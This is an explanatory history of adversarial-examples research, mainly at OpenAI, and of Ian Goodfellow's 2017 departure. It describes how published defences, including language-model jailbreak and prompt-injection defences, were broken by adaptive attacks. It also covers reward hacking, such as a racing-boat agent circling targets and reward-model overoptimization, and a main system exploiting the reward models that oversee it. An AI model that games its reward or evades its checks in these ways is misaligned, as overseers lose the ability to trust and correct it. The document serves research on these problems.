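According to *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), its project was the first to apply PGD training to ImageNet, using Inception v3 and 53 parallel workers. Results on ImageNet have since improved a good deal. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 model with about a billion parameters that keeps 71% accuracy under a standard set of attacks at ε = 4 out of 255. In 2016, the network of Kurakin and colleagues had 7.5% accuracy against an iterative attack at the same ε. Zaremba and colleagues also quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said of his field that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". The ImageNet figures do show progress, but the 2024 model still loses 13 percentage points to changes that people can barely see, and its designers had to decide in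 advance which changes to train against.

### Defences that relied on hidden gradients

Most other defences did much worse. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted by the machine learning conference ICLR for 2018. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, and one was Mądry's.

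Goodfellow had co-written the paper on one of the seven defences, thermometer encoding. It replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the row the same, so the gradient disappears, much as in the airplane example. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards as normal but computed the gradient as if the digits changed smoothly. Combined with adversarial training, thermometer encoding had seemed to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while Mądry's adversarial training alone kept 47%.

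Transferred examples had already cut the thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because a direct attack has more information and should do at least as much damage. Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of a masked gradient, including a transferred attack that outperforms a direct one and a one-step attack that outperforms an iterative one. They also asked anyone proposing a defence to test it with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence.

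### Proofs of robustness

Athalye and colleagues excluded two certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit will change the model's answer. Such proofs supply some of the theory that OpenAI had said was missing. The early proofs covered small perturbations on MNIST, and Tramèr and colleagues noted that they did not extend to other kinds of change and seemed infeasible for ImageNet.

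Randomized smoothing, a method from 2019, can handle larger images. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. A small perturbation barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. Before classifying each copy, later versions remove the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators.

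These guarantees still apply only within the limit, while the second obstacle in OpenAI's post was that a model must be right on every possible input. The same post is the source of the broad definition of adversarial examples that Goodfellow (2018) prefers, which sets no such limit. No certificate of this kind covers his example of an apple in a mesh bag.

### Language models

Attacks on language models come in two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Neither attack has to be a small change to an ordinary input, so a developer cannot set a maximum size of change, ε, and train the model against everything within that limit.

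Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks better when they reason for longer. Neither model had adversarial training for the tasks in the study. On tasks with clear rules, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring planted text, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning does not require the developer to know the attack in advance, and it also improves ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Longer reasoning helped less where the rules were vague. Attackers requesting harmful information often found wording that did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not stop them.

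Two later papers narrow the result. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models easier to attack when the attacker could see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) presents evidence that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training. Extra reasoning would then supplement older defences rather than replace them.

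In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the broadest test of language model defences, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence, which trained the model on known attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of tests to 96%. The most resistant of four filters that screen for malicious text still let through 71% of attacks. The group also held a competition with over 500 human participants, who together beat the defences in every scenario. An automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of those scenarios.

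This is the same problem as OpenAI's third obstacle, eight years later. Nasr and colleagues blame developers' habit of testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence. They consider this worse than the testing practice in image classification a decade earlier. They also draw a parallel with adversarial training on images, which failed when the examples were weak or prepared in advance and gave real protection only when designers searched for strong attacks during training.

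They put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power it would take to break. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well casual attackers would do, and they accept that filters are still worth having because filters block some unsophisticated attempts.

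## How did this work fit OpenAI's safety agenda, and why did Goodfellow leave?

OpenAI presented its work on attacks and defences as safety research as well as security research. In its February 2017 post, it called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term. The phrase echoes the title of Amodei, Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei brought with him to OpenAI as a research agenda. Adversarial examples are not one of the paper's five problems, but it discusses them as a possible weakness in the part of a system that judges how well an agent is doing. The case for treating them as a safety problem depends mostly on that possible weakness.

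### The five problems

Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was at Google Brain when the paper came out in June 2016. Two of his five co-authors were there too, and the other three were at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. He moved to OpenAI that summer, and OpenAI mentioned the paper when it announced his arrival.

The paper deals with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its authors thought that debate about superintelligent machines had become too speculative, and they wanted problems that researchers could study on existing systems. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot.

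- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot can't ask about every object before throwing it away, so it has to learn what people want from occasional checks.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
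- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the agent the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer knows the right objective but it isn't practical to check the agent's behavior against it often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is right, because the agent has too little experience or the wrong kind.

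Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples as one route to reward hacking. An agent's reward may depend on something abstract, such as whether an office is clean. A designer who cannot write a formula for that may train a neural network to judge it, but the network can have adversarial examples. The agent could then earn a high reward without doing the job. They suggested adversarial training, perhaps together with changes to the network's design. They warned that this would solve only part of the problem, since a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could also close its eyes, which does not exploit a flaw in a neural network.

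They noted that another of their proposals resembles Goodfellow's generative adversarial networks. The reward function would itself become an agent and look for situations that the first agent rates highly but a human rates poorly. This checking agent would have to be more capable than the agent it checks.

The paper treats attacks by outsiders as a separate subject. It groups security with privacy and fairness as work that it strongly supports but does not cover. Its acknowledgments list Goodfellow among the many people who gave comments.

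### Two lines of work in one laboratory

In January 2017, after his move, Amodei repeated the same five problems in his slides *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* and illustrated three of them: reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. Universe was a platform, released by OpenAI the month before, on which an agent plays computer games using the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person would. The example of reward hacking came from a post that Amodei had written with Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director. In a boat-racing game, the agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly because this scored more than finishing the race. The slides do not mention adversarial examples.

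Goodfellow drew the connection himself later that month, in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. According to Conn's *Transcript* (2017), he welcomed the growing interest in fooling machine learning models because it offered "a concrete path to study some of the really hard AI control problems". He expected those problems to become much more serious. But when Conn asked what concerned him, he named employment instead, and said that automation might produce a few big winners and a great many losers.

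The February post gave a fuller argument. People usually associate AI safety with controlling agents far more intelligent than humans, and nobody can run experiments on those yet. Adversarial examples show that even simple algorithms already behave in ways their designers did not intend. Clark also co-wrote this post, which may explain why it echoes the title of Amodei's paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. None of that paper's six authors co-wrote the post.

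This is a rather weak reason to study adversarial examples in particular. The racing boat also behaved in a way its designers did not intend, though nobody had attacked it. The post needed a further reason to think that research on attacks would help prevent accidents.

### Accidents without attackers

Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident does not require an attacker, and without one an agent is very unlikely to encounter an FGSM perturbation. Random noise of the same size does little harm. A cleaning robot could therefore have an excellent defence against FGSM perturbations and still knock over a vase.

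In 2018, Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and three colleagues argued that most research on adversarial examples assumed an attacker who could make only small perturbations, though real attackers rarely face that limit. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and his co-authors wanted researchers to start from what a real attacker could do and would want to do.

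The best answer to the first objection is that an agent can end up attacking its own reward function just by trying to maximize its reward. Suppose a learned reward function scores 1,000 equally good plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The error in a randomly chosen plan's score is zero on average, but the highest-scoring plan is overrated by about 3.2 points on average. With a million plans, it is overrated by about 4.9. So an agent that searches more widely also finds larger errors. Real plans differ in quality, so the agent usually gains something real, but part of the apparent gain is error.

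The search is far more efficient if the agent can use the gradient of the reward function. If a learned reward r̂ takes the place of the loss in FGSM, the step becomes

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ r̂(x))

and it raises the predicted reward whether or not the true outcome improves.

Goodfellow, by then back at Google, took up this version of the problem in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, a talk at a December 2017 workshop on aligned artificial intelligence. He presented adversarial examples as inputs that an agent will reach because it is maximising a learned reward, so the problem can arise without an outside attacker.

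This also changes what a defence has to do. Goodfellow pointed out in his 2018 lecture that most machine learning research has assumed that examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a reward function that is wrong once in 10,000 cases is very good. But an agent that searches for high reward does not meet situations at random, and may spend most of its time in the one case that is wrong. It also does not have to stay within ε of any normal input. The argument is therefore a good reason to study adversarial examples in Goodfellow's broad sense, but a much weaker reason to work on defences that hold only against small perturbations, the kind most researchers were testing in 2016.

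OpenAI's later experiments support the claim that agents exploit learned rewards. In June 2017, Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents with a reward function learned from human judgements. When they stopped collecting new judgements during training, some agents behaved oddly. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

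In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in language models. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model harder against an imitation, its score from the imitation kept rising, but its score from the large reward model rose at first and then fell. Fresh human judgements had helped in the earlier experiment, and larger reward models and more data helped in this one. Neither experiment tested whether the defences developed for image classifiers would have helped.

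### Attacks as a tool for designers

Designers can also attack their own systems to find failures before anyone else does. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), posted a few weeks before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deals with failures so bad that even one would be unacceptable. Ordinary training cannot rule these out, because the agent may not meet a situation that triggers one until it is in use. In a companion post, Christiano proposed that a "red team" look for such situations. The designer trains the agent not to fail in the situations the team finds, and then the search begins again.

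This is adversarial training, except that the red team looks for catastrophic behaviour instead of wrong labels and need not keep its inputs close to ordinary ones. Christiano himself wrote that the approach had serious problems and could not work on its own, though he thought it could be combined with other techniques.

The later Go experiments give some support to his doubts, because the attackers kept finding new ways to win. Red teams also face the difficulty of recognising a catastrophe when they find one. In Go they can check the score, but for an agent that gives financial advice or writes software, they may need another learned model to judge the outcome, and that model can make errors too.

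The research organisation FAR AI generalises this concern in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The post distinguishes the main system, which developers will eventually deploy, from the helper systems, such as reward models, that they use to align it. If the main system can exploit flaws in its helpers, it may learn to satisfy them without doing what people want. The post rates a range of popular alignment methods by whether the main system would have the ability and incentive to do this. It rates many as high-risk and all as carrying some risk, though the ratings are subjective.

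In the same post, the writers are less concerned about flaws in the main system. They think an aligned system that outsiders can fool is not necessarily dangerous, especially if it can improve itself enough to fix the flaw. But they allow that even superintelligent systems might never become robust, and they consider that a volatile situation.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had located the danger in agents finding and exploiting errors in a learned reward function. If that is right, the attack on Atari agents was aimed at the less important target. Huang, Goodfellow and their co-authors perturbed the policy's inputs, but the reward came from the game's own score, which the perturbations could not change. The other attacks from Goodfellow's year at OpenAI were on classifiers, so none of this work tested whether an agent would find and exploit such errors.

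But the ranking probably places attacks on the main system too low. A prompt injection can make a well-behaved assistant act against its own user, even if the assistant's training objective has no fault. OpenAI's description of adversarial examples as a safety problem was reasonable for both kinds of harm, but less convincing for the small-perturbation experiments the laboratory had published.

### Why Goodfellow left

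The February post ended by inviting anyone interested in adversarial examples to consider joining OpenAI. Goodfellow left within days of the post's official date. Three explanations for his departure circulated online that spring.

A statement attributed to Goodfellow says that he enjoyed his time at OpenAI and was proud of the work there, but returned to Google Brain because his research on adversarial examples and related subjects, such as differential privacy, had come to involve mostly Google colleagues. A forum commenter who claimed to have asked him in person gave a similar account, and said he moved for reasons of logistics rather than philosophy. According to this commenter, OpenAI had plenty of reinforcement learning researchers but few who worked on generative adversarial networks, and Goodfellow was video-calling his Google collaborators every day. Another commenter, who was critical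 of OpenAI, concluded that Google's researchers were more interested in deep learning security.

The affiliations on his security and privacy papers offer a partial check. The table counts his co-authors on seven of them.

| Paper | At Google | At OpenAI | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep learning with differential privacy | 6 | 0 | 0 |
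| PATE | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Black-box attacks | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Transferability | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Attack on Atari agents | 0 | 2 | 2 |

These numbers fit the statement attributed to Goodfellow fairly well. The two privacy papers had eight different co-authors between them, seven of whom were at Google. The fit is weaker for adversarial examples, because Nicolas Papernot and others at Penn State were also frequent collaborators. But only the Atari paper had co-authors from OpenAI, and both of them were also at Berkeley. In the January interview, Goodfellow also mentioned "my own collaborators" at Google Brain when he described the printed photographs. A later speaker biography, RSA Conference's *Ian Goodfellow*, credits him and his collaborators at Google with some of the first research on the security and privacy of deep learning.

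The commenter's detail about generative adversarial networks is harder to reconcile with the papers. Goodfellow's best-known paper on them from that year, about techniques for training them, had five co-authors, all at OpenAI. The commenter may have confused generative adversarial networks with adversarial examples, in which case the two accounts agree. Or Goodfellow may have been discussing generative networks with people at Google but not yet published anything with them.

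The critic's explanation has the least support. It relied on the statement attributed to Goodfellow, which contains no comparison of how much the two laboratories cared about security. Google had more people for him to work with on security, but it was also a much larger organisation. OpenAI had hired him mainly for other work, so its shortage of security specialists is unsurprising and does not show indifference to the subject. None of the three accounts describes a disagreement about safety.

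Back at Google Brain, Goodfellow led a research group on adversarial machine learning, according to *Ian Goodfellow*, a profile by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. He calls the group the Google Brain Red Team in *Spotlight on our Alumni*, an interview with Mila, the Montreal institute where he had trained.

OpenAI kept working on adversarial examples after Goodfellow left. In July 2017 it published *Robust Adversarial Inputs*, a post by Anish Athalye, who had printed a picture of a kitten that a classifier mistook for a desktop computer from many distances and angles. A week earlier, other researchers had claimed that self-driving cars would be hard to fool because they see each object from several positions. In February 2018, Athalye and two other researchers broke thermometer encoding, a defence that Goodfellow had helped write up after returning to Google.
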